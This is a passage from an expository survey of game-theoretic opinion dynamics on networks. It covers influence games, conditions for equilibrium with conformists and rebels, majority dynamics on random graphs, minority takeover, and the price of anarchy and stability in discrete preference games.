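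An equilibrium may not exist even when every agent wants to differ from its neighbours. Vanelli and colleagues give the example of three agents in a one-way ring, each of whom wants to differ from the next. Agent 1 must differ from agent 2, who must differ from agent 3, so agents 1 and 3 must agree. But agent 3 must differ from agent 1, so no equilibrium exists. If the links are mutual, the weights are symmetric and the triangle does have equilibria, in which two agents show one opinion and the third shows the other. Each of the two who agree has one neighbour with each opinion, so neither gains by switching.

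### Influence games

Irfan and Ortiz define a general model that covers all these cases. In their *linear influence games*, agents choose between −1 and 1, and agent i has a payoff of

x_i · (the sum of w_ij · x_j over all other agents j − t_i).

The influence weights w_ij and thresholds t_i can be positive, negative or zero, and w_ij need not equal w_ji. Agent i chooses 1 when the weighted sum of the other agents' choices exceeds t_i and −1 when it is below t_i. If the two are equal, either choice is a best response. The model suits senators, because a senator's vote may lead party colleagues to vote the same way and opponents to vote the other way.

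Irfan and Ortiz prove that every two-option game in which an agent adds up separate payoffs from each neighbour has the same equilibria as some linear influence game. To find a neighbour's weight, we add the two payoffs for matching, subtract the two for mismatching and divide by four. The two firms that needed 60% of their partners on technology 1 had payoffs of 5 and 4 for matching and 1 and 3 for mismatching, so each partner gets a weight of (5 + 4 − 1 − 3)/4 = 1.25. The same method gives a threshold of 0.25 per partner. The weight is negative if the mismatching payoffs have the larger sum.

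| Type of influence game | Does an equilibrium exist? | How hard is it to find one? |
|---|---|---|
| No negative weights | always | fast |
| Symmetric weights, any signs | always | PLS-complete if thresholds are zero |
| Tree, any weights | sometimes | fast, and the same method detects when there is none |
| Any network, any weights | sometimes | NP-complete even to decide whether one exists |

The method for trees starts at the ends of the branches. For each agent, it records which opinions could be part of an equilibrium on that branch, given each opinion of the next agent along. After it reaches the last agent, it works backwards to assign the opinions. Its running time is proportional to the number of agents times the largest number of neighbours any agent has.

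For general networks, the proof turns a logical formula into a game with an agent for each variable and each clause, so that the game has an equilibrium exactly when some choice of values for its variables makes the formula true. It is also NP-complete to decide whether a given group all choose 1 in some equilibrium, or whether at least k agents do. Deciding whether exactly one equilibrium remains when a given group chooses 1 is co-NP-complete, and Irfan and Ortiz's search for the most influential individuals requires answering this question.

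Counting equilibria is #P-complete even on a star, where finding one is easy. Suppose each outer agent is indifferent when the centre shows 1 but must show −1 when the centre does. The centre shows 1 only if the outer agents who show 1 have enough total weight. Counting the equilibria then requires counting the sets of weights that reach a given total, a version of the knapsack problem.

### Flipping the labels of one camp

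A network with negative weights is *balanced* if its agents form two camps, and agents want to match members of their own camp and differ from members of the other. Such a network is equivalent to one with only positive weights. If we swap the names of the two opinions for everyone in one camp, wanting to differ becomes wanting to match, and every weight becomes positive.

Vanelli and colleagues include an example with four agents, in which 1 and 4 form one camp and 2 and 3 form the other:

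| Agent | Original weights | Weights after swapping the labels of 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent 2: −2; agent 4: +2 | agent 2: +2; agent 4: +2 |
| 2 | agent 1: −2; agent 3: +1 | agent 1: +2; agent 3: +1 |
| 3 | agent 1: −1; agent 2: +1; agent 4: −2 | agent 1: +1; agent 2: +1; agent 4: +2 |
| 4 | agent 1: +2; agent 2: −1 | agent 1: +2; agent 2: +1 |

The original weights are neither symmetric nor all positive, so no result in the first table of this section guarantees an equilibrium. After the swap, the weights are all positive, and both consensus states are equilibria. In the original labels, each of these equilibria has agents 1 and 4 showing one opinion and agents 2 and 3 showing the other. There are no other equilibria, because after the swap no split of the agents produces two cohesive camps.

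Everything that depends only on positive weights carries over in the same way, including the two-phase order. If agents have private beliefs, the belief b_i becomes 1 − b_i for each agent i whose labels we swap.

Balance is easy to check by assigning agents to two camps. The first agent can go in either camp. Each agent connected to it by a positive weight joins the same camp, each agent connected by a negative weight joins the other, and the process continues through the network. The network is balanced if no agent is assigned to both camps. Matching pennies is not balanced, because A's weight puts the two agents in the same camp and B's weight puts them in different ones. A triangle of agents who all want to differ from their neighbors is also not balanced, but a ring of four such agents is.

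### A cohesive core

Few real networks are perfectly balanced, but a balanced core may be enough. Vanelli and colleagues divide the agents into a core and the rest. Without private beliefs, an equilibrium exists if:

- the core is balanced;
- each core member has at least half of its total weight, ignoring signs, inside the core;
- the other agents can reach an equilibrium among themselves when the core's opinions are fixed.

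The last condition always holds if the weights among the other agents are symmetric or balanced. Each core member holds its camp's opinion, and agents outside the core cannot outvote the core members. This is the same cohesion test as before, with negative weights counted by their absolute value.

For example, suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle with weights of 1. Agent 3 also wants to match agent 4, with weight w, while agent 4 wants to differ from agent 3. If w ≤ 2, the triangle is a cohesive core, so there is an equilibrium in which its members agree and agent 4 disagrees with them. If w > 2, agent 3 always prefers to match agent 4, who always prefers to differ, so there is no equilibrium.

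Agents may never reach an equilibrium even when one exists. In another of Vanelli and colleagues' examples, seven agents who all want to match include two groups of three, each listening only to its own members. The only equilibria are the two in which all seven agree. If the two groups start with opposite opinions, neither will ever change, so no order of moves reaches an equilibrium.

A stronger condition on the core rules this out. For every split of the core into two opposing sides (after any swap of labels), some member must prefer to change sides even if all its neighbours outside the core support its current opinion. If core members also have more than half of their weight inside the core and the weights among the other agents are symmetric, agents who move one at a time in random order eventually reach a set of equilibria and never leave it. The triangle with agent 4 meets these conditions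 when w < 2.

### Populations of conformists and rebels

In many models, the sign belongs to the agent instead of the link, so some people want to match all their neighbours and others want to differ from all of them. Economists call them coordinating and anti-coordinating agents, or conformists and rebels. If links are mutual, populations of only one type have symmetric weights, so they converge as described earlier. *Characterizing Oscillations in Heterogeneous Populations of Coordinators and Anticoordinators* (2022) cites separate proofs of this.

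Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Coevolution of Actions and Opinions in Networks of Coordinating and Anti-Coordinating Agents*, extend this to agents who have both a yes-or-no action and an opinion on a continuous scale. For example, someone choosing between two restaurants might trust friends' views about which is better but still prefer the less crowded one. The paper proves convergence to an equilibrium when all agents coordinate or all anti-coordinate, but not when the two types are mixed.

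Mixtures cause trouble where conformists and rebels are neighbours, because each such pair is a small game of matching pennies. Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, study networks that also contain stubborn agents, who never change. They prove that an equilibrium exists if any of these conditions holds:

- No conformist is linked to a rebel.
- For one of the two opinions, every conformist has at least half of its neighbours among other conformists and stubborn agents with that opinion.
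- The rebels can form two opposing groups, so that each rebel has at least half of its neighbours among rebels in the other group and stubborn agents who share that group's opinion.

In the second case, the conformists can all hold the same opinion whatever the rebels do, and the rebels can then settle among themselves. In the third case, the rebels can keep their opinions whatever the conformists do, and the conformists adjust to them.

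Pei, Cao and Zhang (2026), in *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games*, show how restrictive the conditions for equilibrium are when every link joins a conformist to a rebel. In an equilibrium, each conformist agrees with at least half of its neighbours, so at least half of all links join agents who agree. Each rebel agrees with at most half of its neighbours, so at most half of all links do. Exactly half of the links must therefore join agents who agree, so every agent agrees with exactly half of its neighbours and must have an even number of them. If four conformists are each linked to the same four rebels, the network has equilibria in which both groups split two against two. Removing one conformist leaves each rebel with three neighbours, so no equilibrium exists.

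Cao and colleagues prove that large sparse random networks with randomly placed types almost certainly have no equilibrium. The proof relies on finding a linked conformist and rebel whose other neighbours are all stubborn and evenly divided between 0 and 1. Those neighbours' influences cancel out, so the pair plays matching pennies forever. One such pair anywhere in the network rules out an equilibrium.

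The network size required depends heavily on the average number of neighbours. If conformists, rebels and the two kinds of stubborn agent are equally common, a network of 10,000 agents with four neighbours each on average contains about four such pairs. With an average of sixteen neighbours, a network would need over 400 million agents to contain one such pair on average. Cao and colleagues' simulations use 1,000 agents with an average of sixteen neighbours, and some of those networks still have no equilibrium, so other obstacles matter too.

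They therefore approximate the process with equations for the share of each type that holds each opinion. The equations can oscillate forever only if the number of conformist–rebel links exceeds twice the square root of (conformist–conformist links × rebel–rebel links). With 400 links among conformists and 100 among rebels, the threshold is 400 conformist–rebel links. Exceeding the threshold doesn't guarantee lasting oscillation.

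The results differ when everyone responds to the whole population instead of to a few neighbours. *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals* (2022) notes that mixed populations may fluctuate forever even if an equilibrium exists. However, *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* (2023) proves that these fluctuations almost surely vanish as the population grows. One agent's switch barely changes the overall shares in a large population, but on a sparse network a conformist and a rebel can keep switching in response to each other, however large the population.

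## Predicting which equilibrium is reached

Most networks have several equilibria, and the process can stop in any of them. Suppose the centre of a star starts at 1 and its four outer agents start at 0. Everyone ends at 1 if the outer agents move first and at 0 if the centre does. If all five move together, the centre and the outer agents swap opinions forever.

So we can't predict the outcome from the starting count of one against four. If we pick the next agent at random, everyone ends at 1 with probability 3/5. An outer agent switches before the centre does with probability 4/5, and another follows before the centre with probability 3/4. The centre then faces a tie and keeps its opinion, and the remaining outer agents copy it. With a hundred outer agents instead of four, everyone still ends at 1 with probability 50.5%.

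### Same count, different outcomes

A path of five agents, each linked to the next with weight 1, is a better test because no agent has more than two neighbours. Two agents start at 1 and three at 0, and agents move one at a time.

| Agents who start at 1 | Agents at 1 in the end |
|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 or 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 or 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 0, 2 or 5 |

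The other four ways to place two 1s are mirror images of these. The minority opinion can become the majority in five of the ten starts, and in two of those five it does so whatever the order of moves.

For other networks, we only need to try two orders. The up-then-down order gives the most 1s that agents can reach from a given start, and its reverse gives the fewest. If the two runs agree, every order leads to the same equilibrium. If they disagree about only a few agents, we can still predict the opinions of all the others. *Minority Becomes Majority in Social Networks* (Auletta, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2014) uses the up-then-down run to decide quickly whether a given minority can win.

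### Networks where a minority can win

Auletta and colleagues also ask which networks protect the initial majority from every possible start and every order of moves. Very few do. If the number of agents is odd, the majority is safe only when there are no links at all or when everyone is linked to everyone else. If the number is even, a few more networks are safe:

- each agent is linked to all the others except at most one;
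- all agents but one are linked to each other, and the last has at most two links;
- all agents but one have exactly one non-neighbour each, some of them aren't linked to each other, and the last agent has at most four links.

On every other network, some minority can end up with at least half of the agents. For an odd number of agents, the proof constructs such a minority:

1. Divide the agents into two parts, one with a single member more than the other, so that as few links as possible join the parts.
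2. No member of the larger part then has more neighbours in the other part than in its own, because moving it across would give a division with the same sizes and fewer links between the parts.
3. Choose a member of the larger part who has more neighbours inside it than outside. Start this agent and the whole smaller part at 0, and the rest of the larger part at 1.
4. The chosen agent sees a majority of 1s and switches. The whole larger part now shows 1, and none of its members wants to leave.

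Nobody qualifies in step 3 if every member of the larger part has as many neighbours inside it as outside. A small change to the division then makes someone qualify, unless the network is one of the safe ones.

On the path of five agents, the larger part is {1, 2, 3}, which contains both of agent 2's neighbours. So agents 1 and 3 start at 1 and the others at 0. After agent 2 switches, the states are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Agents 3 and 4 then face ties and the others agree with all their neighbours, so the process stops with three 1s.

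The minority wins only if agent 2 moves first. Agents 1 and 3 also want to switch in the starting state, and if either goes first, everyone ends at 0. In a random order, each of the three is equally likely to switch first, so the minority wins one time in three. If all five agents move together, the state goes to (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), then (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and everyone reaches 0 at the third step.

### The swing player

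*Discrete Preference Games in Heterogeneous Social Networks* (Auletta, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2016) studies agents with private preferences, where α_i is the importance of agent i's preference. Everyone starts by showing the option they prefer. A swing player is an agent who gains by switching in this starting state and whose switch gives the minority's option a majority that no later best responses can reverse.

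As before, an agent's preference counts as much as α/(1 − α) neighbours. Only the whole part of this number matters, and we call it a. An agent with d neighbours in a network of n agents is *stubborn* if a is at least as large as either d or n − 1 − d, for two different reasons:

- If d ≤ a, the agent keeps its preference even when all its neighbours disagree.
- If n − 1 − d ≤ a, the agent sees nearly everyone. Suppose it prefers 0, like most of the population, so at most (n − 1)/2 agents show 1. Opinion 1 then leads among its neighbours by at most n − 1 − d, which isn't enough to override the preference.

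Auletta and colleagues prove that if n is odd and at least one agent isn't stubborn, some assignment of preferences has a swing player. They can also find both quickly. In a group of 11 with α = 2/3 for everyone, a is 2, so members with at most two neighbours or at least eight are stubborn. If even one member has between three and seven neighbours, the majority is at risk under some assignment of preferences.

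The result guarantees only that one vulnerable assignment exists, and the minority in the construction is one agent short of a majority. The 2014 paper proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a minority of less than about a quarter of the agents can win. The 2016 paper extends this hardness result to initial majorities of up to about 92% of the agents. Checking whether a proposed minority wins is easy, so the difficulty lies in choosing its members.

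These theorems assume that agents move one at a time and switch only when they strictly gain. *Robustness in Discrete Preference Games* (Auletta, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2017) also lets agents switch when tied, and minorities can still win on almost every network. In its experiments, the minority still wins wherever it could before when a random subset of agents moves at each step or when neighbours have unequal weights. The same holds, with very few exceptions, when all agents move together.

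### Complete networks

On a complete network, the initial majority always wins. If s of the n agents show 1 and s is more than half, an agent at 1 sees s − 1 others at 1 and n − s at 0. Since s − 1 is at least n − s, the agent stays at 1. Only agents at 0 want to move, and each move makes the majority larger. Ferraioli and Ventre use this argument to show that each agent moves at most once. If the group starts evenly split, the first agent to move decides the outcome.

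Ferraioli and Ventre apply the argument to groups under growing pressure to agree, such as a hiring panel with a deadline. At first, members may stick to their favourite candidates. Once a single disagreement is worse for members than giving up their favourite, they switch, always to a candidate with at least as much support as their current one. A panel of n members agrees within n − 1 moves, and takes exactly n − 1 if every member began with a different favourite.

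The majority opinion cannot lose when everyone sees everyone, but it can lose on nearly any other network if someone chooses the starting opinions and the order in which people update. It does much better when the starting opinions are random. Auletta and colleagues cite proofs that on expanders, a random start with a clear enough majority leads to consensus on the majority's opinion with high probability. Expanders are networks in which every large group has many links to the rest. A carefully chosen minority can still win on these networks.

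### How a small lead grows on a random network

Suppose each pair of agents is linked with probability p, so that an agent has about d = pn neighbours. Each agent chooses its starting opinion by a coin toss, and then all agents update their opinions at the same time. In a network of 100 million agents, one opinion typically starts with about √n, or 10,000, more agents than the other, a lead of 0.01%.

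The majority rule amplifies this lead. If opinion 1 leads by L agents, an agent's neighbours favour 1 by dL/n on average, but chance makes this margin vary by about √d. The agent's probability of choosing 1 is therefore higher than 1/2 by roughly

0.4 · (dL/n)/√d = 0.4 · √d · L/n.

Over all n agents, this gives a new lead of about 0.8 · √d · L. If each agent has 100 neighbours, a lead of 10,000 becomes about 80,000 in one step. Agents with more neighbours amplify the lead more because they sample the population more accurately.

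This calculation is reliable only for the first step, because after that agent i's neighbours hold opinions that i influenced. Each neighbour leans only slightly towards i's starting opinion, but the combined lean of all d neighbours is about 0.8 · √d, which is almost as large as the chance variation and far larger than the effect of the lead. By the same rough calculation, an agent has about a 79% chance of holding its starting opinion after two steps.

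### The conjecture and its proofs

In 2016, Itai Benjamini and four co-authors conjectured that a random start on such a network leads to near-consensus, with at least 99% of agents holding the same opinion, if the average number of neighbours grows without limit as n grows. They proved that when p is at least of order n^(−1/2), agents reach full consensus by day 4 (the start is day 1) with probability at least 0.4. At that threshold, each of 100 million agents would have about 10,000 neighbours.

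Fountoulakis, Kang and Makai later raised the probability close to 1 in the same range. Chakraborti, Kim, Lee and Tran extended the result to link probabilities of about n^(−3/5), and Jaffe to n^(−2/3), which is about 460 neighbours per agent for 100 million agents. These proofs followed the random process for at most three days and then relied on general properties of random networks. On even sparser networks, the lead is still small after three days, so a proof has to follow the echoes for longer.

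Gopal Goel and Ashwin Sah did this in September 2026 in *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs*. They sort agents by their whole history of opinions, which gives 2^k classes on day k, and count how many neighbours each agent has in each class. If the start were perfectly balanced, swapping the two opinions would leave the process unchanged, so the echoes favour neither side overall. That leaves the effect of the initial lead, which they prove favours the leading opinion in every class. The paper comes with a proof in the proof checker Lean.

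Their theorem covers any average number of neighbours that is at least a fixed power of n, however small the power. If p is about n^(−θ), with θ between 1/2 and 1, then with high probability everyone agrees by day

2 · ⌊1/(1 − θ)⌋ + 3,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The winning opinion is the one that led at the start. For θ = 0.75, 1/(1 − θ) is 4, so the group agrees by day 11, after ten updates.

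For a network of 100 million agents, who then have 100 neighbours each on average, the 11 days break down roughly as follows. The lead grows about tenfold a day, from 10,000 on day 1 to the order of the population size on day 5. By the theorem, it becomes a fixed share of the population within one more day. The remaining minority then shrinks by a factor of about 100 a day, so it disappears within five more days.

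| θ | Average neighbours among 100 million agents | Consensus by day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1,600 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 23 |

The theorem holds for "sufficiently large" n, which can mean very large, as the last row shows. The agents there have six neighbours on average, but about 180,000 of the 100 million have none and never change their opinion, so the group cannot agree. At θ = 0.9, isolated agents disappear only when n exceeds about 10^15.

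The conjecture remains open when the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than every power of n, for example like (log n)². It doesn't cover networks where the average number of neighbours stays constant as the population grows, which is probably the more realistic case.

### The power of few

Choosing initial opinions by coin toss produces a lead of about √n, but much smaller leads can matter in dense networks. Let Δ be half the initial lead, which is the number of agents who would have to switch sides to make the start even. After one step, Δ contributes a lead of order Δ · √(pn), while chance alone produces a lead of about √n. So the initial lead matters once Δ · √p is no longer small. If p is a constant such as 1/2, a few agents are enough, however large the network. Tran and Vu called this the *power of few*, and Sah and Sawhney later established a "power of one".

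Proving that the initial majority wins requires a larger lead in sparser networks. Tran and Vu proved that it wins if pΔ is at least 10 and pΔ² grows without limit. For 100 million agents with 100 neighbours each, the first condition requires Δ to be at least 10 million, which is a 60–40 split. Jaffe's condition lowers this to roughly 100,000, ignoring constants. Goel and Sah's theorem requires only about 10,000, but it applies only to leads of about that size.

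### Networks with few neighbours

The outcome differs when agents have a small fixed number of neighbours. *Minority Takeover in Majority Dynamics* (Jankola, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) studies large random networks in which every agent has exactly d neighbours and all agents update simultaneously. With d = 4, a random start typically leads to consensus on 1 only if at least about 73% of agents start at 1. Closer to an even split, both opinions survive, and either all agents stop changing or some keep alternating.

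Far fewer 1s can produce consensus if the starting configuration is carefully chosen. Jankola and colleagues use methods from statistical physics to estimate the smallest share of 1s that can do so within a given number of steps.

| Neighbours per agent | Smallest share, within 2 steps | Smallest share, within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.4% | 55.3% |
| 4 | 52.9% | 48.6% |
| 6 | 50.5% | 46.1% |
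| 8 | 49.3% | 45.0% |

These are estimates of the lowest possible share, and the true minimum may be higher. But Jankola and colleagues also found winning minorities on particular networks with four or more neighbours per agent, using an algorithm that estimates how likely each agent is to start at 1 in a successful run, strengthens those tendencies and repeats. Simulated annealing, a standard search method, found none. It is still not known whether a minority can take over when everyone has three neighbours.

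When agents have four neighbours, 49% of them can bring everyone to their side in three steps if they are in the right places, while 70% in random places typically can't. The number of agents who start on each side is therefore a poor predictor of the equilibrium on such networks, even though the networks are random.

### When people mostly meet those who agree

*Majority Dynamics on Assortative Sparse Stochastic Block Models* (Dumitriu, Ju and Wang, 2026) studies agents who mostly meet people who share their opinion. The network is redrawn at every step, and two agents are linked with probability a · log n/n if they agree and b · log n/n if they disagree, where a > b > 1.

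Suppose a majority share s of the population holds opinion 1. An agent at 0 sees 1s in proportion to b · s and 0s in proportion to a · (1 − s). Opinion 1 therefore wins quickly only if b · s is at least about a · (1 − s), in which case everyone agrees within three steps. With a = 8 and b = 2, s must be at least about 80%.

With a smaller majority, opinion 1 still wins, but it takes about n^I steps, where

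I = (√(a(1 − s)) − √(b · s))².

For a = 8, b = 2 and a 60% majority, I is about 0.48. A network of a million agents then needs roughly 770 steps, because the majority grows only on the rare occasions when a 0 meets mostly 1s.

The winning opinion is predictable here because the network changes at each step. On a fixed network, two cohesive groups could hold different opinions forever. Redrawing the links gives every agent new chances to meet agents who hold the other opinion, so the model suits changing encounters better than lasting friendships.

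### When one option pays more

With unequal payoffs, the start matters much less. *Best response dynamics on random graphs* defines the payoff skew

λ = [u(1,1) − u(0,1)] / [u(0,0) − u(1,0)],

where u(a, b) is again the payoff from showing a to a neighbour who shows b. The threshold share for opinion 1 is then 1/(1 + λ). For the two firms choosing a technology, λ = (5 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 2/3, which gives the threshold of 60% found earlier.

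Suppose each firm has 100 partners and chooses its first technology by tossing a coin. About half of a firm's partners then use technology 1, but the firm will use it in the next round only if more than 60 of them do. About 2% of firms have that many, so nearly all firms use technology 0 after one round, and practically all do after two. They end up on technology 0 even though they would all earn more if they all used technology 1.

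If λ isn't 1 and the average number of neighbours exceeds a multiple of log n that depends on the payoffs, a random start leads to consensus after a single round with high probability. On sparser networks, the largest connected part still reaches consensus, in a number of rounds proportional to log n, as long as the link probability is above a threshold that also depends on the payoffs. We can predict the winner from the payoffs alone when they are unequal, because the advantage is there from the first round, whereas with equal payoffs the group has to amplify a tiny lead.

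### Steering a group to a chosen equilibrium

We may want to select an equilibrium rather than predict one. Irfan and Ortiz call a set of agents influential for a desired equilibrium if no other equilibrium has all of those agents showing the same opinions as in the desired one. A planner might prefer the smallest such set.

In one example, six agents each want to match the majority of their neighbours, and the goal is for everyone to choose 1. Fixing agents 1 and 6 at 1 leaves consensus on 1 as the only equilibrium, although both agents are at the fringes of the network. Fixing agents 3 and 4 also works. Fixing agents 1, 2 and 3 leaves a second equilibrium, even though it fixes more agents.

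The two triangles with w = 1 behave in the same way. In each of their four equilibria, the members of a triangle agree, so the opinions of one agent from each triangle determine everyone's. Agents 1, 2 and 3 all belong to the same triangle, and the members of the other triangle can still hold either opinion.

An influential set identifies an equilibrium, but holding its members at 1 may not lead the group to it. Suppose everyone in the two triangles starts at 0, and we hold agents 1 and 6 at 1. Agents 2 and 5 each face a tie and stay at 0. Agents 3 and 4 each see two 0s and one 1, so they stay at 0 too. This state isn't an equilibrium of the original game, since agents 1 and 6 would switch back if we released them. Irfan and Ortiz's definition therefore excludes it. If agents toss coins when tied, the others all eventually switch to 1.

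If agents keep their opinion in a tie, fixing any two agents at 1 is not enough to move this group from all 0 to all 1, but fixing agents 1, 2 and 5 is. Agent 3 sees two 1s and switches, agent 4 then sees agents 3 and 5 at 1 and switches, and agent 6 switches after that. We can then release the three fixed agents, and the group stays at 1 because consensus is an equilibrium.

Irfan and Ortiz deliberately leave out the path to equilibrium because nobody can observe it in their applications. Their example is the US Senate's 74–26 vote for the Budget Control Act in August 2011. Despite heavy media coverage, it would be hard to reconstruct how the senators reached that agreement. Their method suits cases like this, where we see only final votes and want to know which senators' votes would determine the rest. A campaign that starts from known opinions also has to consider the order of moves and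 the tie rule.

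## Judging how good an equilibrium is

Before steering a group towards one equilibrium, a planner needs a way to compare it with the others. The usual measure is the social cost, which is the sum of all the agents' costs. In the discrete preference game, it is

α · (the number of agents who don't show their preferred option) + 2(1 − α) · (the number of links whose two ends disagree).

The 2 appears because each disagreement counts against both agents. The potential function has the same two terms but counts each link between disagreeing agents only once.

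Suppose A and B are neighbours, A prefers 0, B prefers 1, and α = 0.6. If both show their preferred option, each has a cost of 0.4 from the disagreement, so the social cost is 0.8. If B shows 0 instead, B's cost is 0.6 and A's is 0, so the social cost is 0.6, the lowest possible. This state isn't an equilibrium, because B can switch back to 1, which lowers B's cost by 0.2 but raises A's by 0.4. The only equilibrium is the state where each shows its own preference, and its social cost is a third higher than the optimum.

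This conflict arises only when agents have preferences of their own. In the basic model, when an agent switches opinion, its neighbours' total cost changes by exactly as much as its own, so every best response also helps the group. With a private preference, the neighbours share the cost of a disagreement but not the agent's cost of giving up its preference. Chierichetti and colleagues show that an agent gives its preference the weight of α/(1 − α) neighbours, while minimising the social cost would require half that weight. At α = 0.6, the two weights are 1.5 and 0.75, so B does not give way to one neighbour, although the group would be better off if it did.

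Two ratios measure how much a group loses in equilibrium. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. *Bounding the inefficiency of compromise in opinion formation* (Caragiannis, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2017) calls the first pessimistic and the second optimistic, and credits the first to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) and the second to Anshelevich and colleagues (2008). A and B have only one equilibrium, so both ratios are 0.8/0.6 = 4/3.

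### Computing the best assignment

With two options, we can find the optimum without trying every assignment:

1. Add two extra nodes, one fixed at 0 and the other at 1.
2. Link each agent to the extra node for its preferred option, with weight α.
3. Give each link between two agents weight 2(1 − α).
4. Divide the nodes into two sides, with the extra nodes on opposite sides, so that the links between the sides have the smallest possible total weight.

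Each division corresponds to an assignment of opinions, and the total weight of the links it cuts is that assignment's social cost. It cuts a link of weight α for each agent on the opposite side from its preferred option, and a link of weight 2(1 − α) for each pair of agents who disagree. Step 4 is the minimum cut problem, which standard network-flow algorithms solve quickly. Ferraioli and colleagues, who credit the method to Escoffier and co-authors, use it when each agent i has a private belief b_i between 0 and 1. Agent i then has a link of weight b_i² to the node fixed at 1 and a link of weight (1 − b_i)² to the node fixed at 0.

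For A and B, the construction gives a chain of three links with weights 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. The minimum cut goes through one of the outer links, so one agent gives way. If we count the disagreement once instead of twice, the middle link has weight 0.4 and the minimum cut goes through it, which gives the equilibrium. In general, counting each disagreement once gives the state with the lowest potential, which is always an equilibrium. A planner can therefore compute an equilibrium and the optimum with the same method and compare them.

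### The worst equilibrium

Suppose three agents are all neighbours, all prefer 0, and have α = 0.6. If everyone shows 0, every agent's cost is 0. If everyone shows 1, each agent has a cost of 0.6 for going against its preference, but an agent that switched alone would have a cost of 0.8 for disagreeing with the other two. Consensus on 1 is therefore an equilibrium with a social cost of 1.8, while the optimum is 0, so the price of anarchy is unbounded. Chierichetti and colleagues construct such a group for every α below 1, though larger values of α need more agents, such as ten at α = 0.9.

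The three agents could escape if they all switched together, but a joint switch by the agents who prefer the other opinion doesn't always help them. Suppose ten agents are all neighbours, with α = 0.4, and nine prefer 0 while one prefers 1. If everyone shows 1, each of the nine has a cost of 0.4, for a total of 3.6. If everyone shows 0, only the tenth agent has a cost, and the total is 0.4. Yet if the nine switched from 1 to 0 together, each one's cost would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, because it would disagree with the tenth. They would benefit only if the tenth switched too, which would raise the tenth's cost from 0 to 0.4.

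### Opinions that nobody holds

Chierichetti and colleagues compare consensus on an option nobody prefers to a "superstitious" belief that everyone expresses and nobody dares to disown. Psychologists study a related phenomenon called *pluralistic ignorance*, in which people privately disagree with a norm but wrongly think that few others do. In a standard example, students who didn't understand a lecture ask no questions because each one thinks the rest understood it. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022) summarises Prentice and Miller's study of campus drinking, in which most students privately opposed heavy drinking but thought that their peers favoured it. By December, the men had tended to adopt the norm as their own view.

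The two ideas differ. Lütz and Wardil (2024) argue in *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance* that pluralistic ignorance requires people to misread the group's norm, as well as a gap between private and public opinion. Each of the three agents above could know that the other two prefer 0 and still lose by switching alone. Ye and colleagues describe social norms that persist in this way, where everyone would gain if everyone changed but the first people to change would lose.

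Telling people what others really think should undermine a bad norm that rests on a misperception of those views, but it should make no difference if the norm is only a coordination equilibrium. Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2020) compared the two explanations in an experiment in *'Everybody's doing it'* and found clear support for the misperception explanation, known as pluralistic ignorance. That is evidence against using the best-response model alone to predict how long bad norms last. Its agents respond only to the opinions currently on display, whereas people who learn that others share their view may expect them to switch as well.

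Luo and colleagues explain false consensus without any misperception of the facts. Their agents all know the truth but won't move towards it if that means more disagreement. A false consensus lasts on every network, however much the agents dislike it, because the first to speak up would face new disagreement. In the discrete preference game, by contrast, a false consensus at α = 0.9 lasts only if everyone has at least nine neighbours.

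In Luo and colleagues' model, someone who states the truth never goes back to the false opinion. A single truth-teller, whoever it is, is certain to lead everyone else to state the truth exactly when the network has no strictly cohesive set except the whole group. A ring with equal weights meets this condition. Each neighbour of the truth-teller faces a tie, so it can state the truth without any more disagreement, and then its other neighbour can do the same. The two triangles with w = 1 don't meet it. If agent 1 states the truth, agents 2 and 3 can follow, but two of agent 4's three neighbours still state the false opinion, so agent 4 does too. If nobody states the truth at the start, no network guarantees that anyone ever will.

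*The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gelfand et al., 2026) models pluralistic ignorance in "tight" cultures, which have strict norms, and "loose" ones, which are more flexible. According to the paper, sharing accurate information works best in loose cultures, and making it easier to speak up can start change in tight ones. Only the second remedy has a counterpart in the discrete preference game, which is raising α. Once α exceeds 2/3, each of the three agents shows 0 whatever the other two do, and the false consensus ends.

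### The best equilibrium

The best equilibrium has a social cost at most twice the optimum. To prove this, let x be the state with the lowest potential Φ and y the state with the lowest social cost SC.

- SC(x) ≤ 2Φ(x), because the social cost doubles one of the potential's two terms and leaves the other as it is.
- Φ(x) ≤ Φ(y), because x has the lowest potential of all states.
- Φ(y) ≤ SC(y), because the potential never exceeds the social cost.

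Together, these give SC(x) ≤ 2SC(y). Since x is an equilibrium, the price of stability is at most 2. The argument works for any number of options.

For two options and equal weights, Chierichetti and colleagues find the exact worst case for each α. If α is at most 1/2 or equal to 2/3, some optimal state is always an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. For every other α below 1, the largest possible price of stability is

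2 · ⌈α/(1 − α) − 1⌉ · (1 − α)/α,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

| α | Neighbours a preference is worth to the agent | Neighbours it is worth to the group | Largest price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 1.17 | 1.71 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4.5 | 1.78 |

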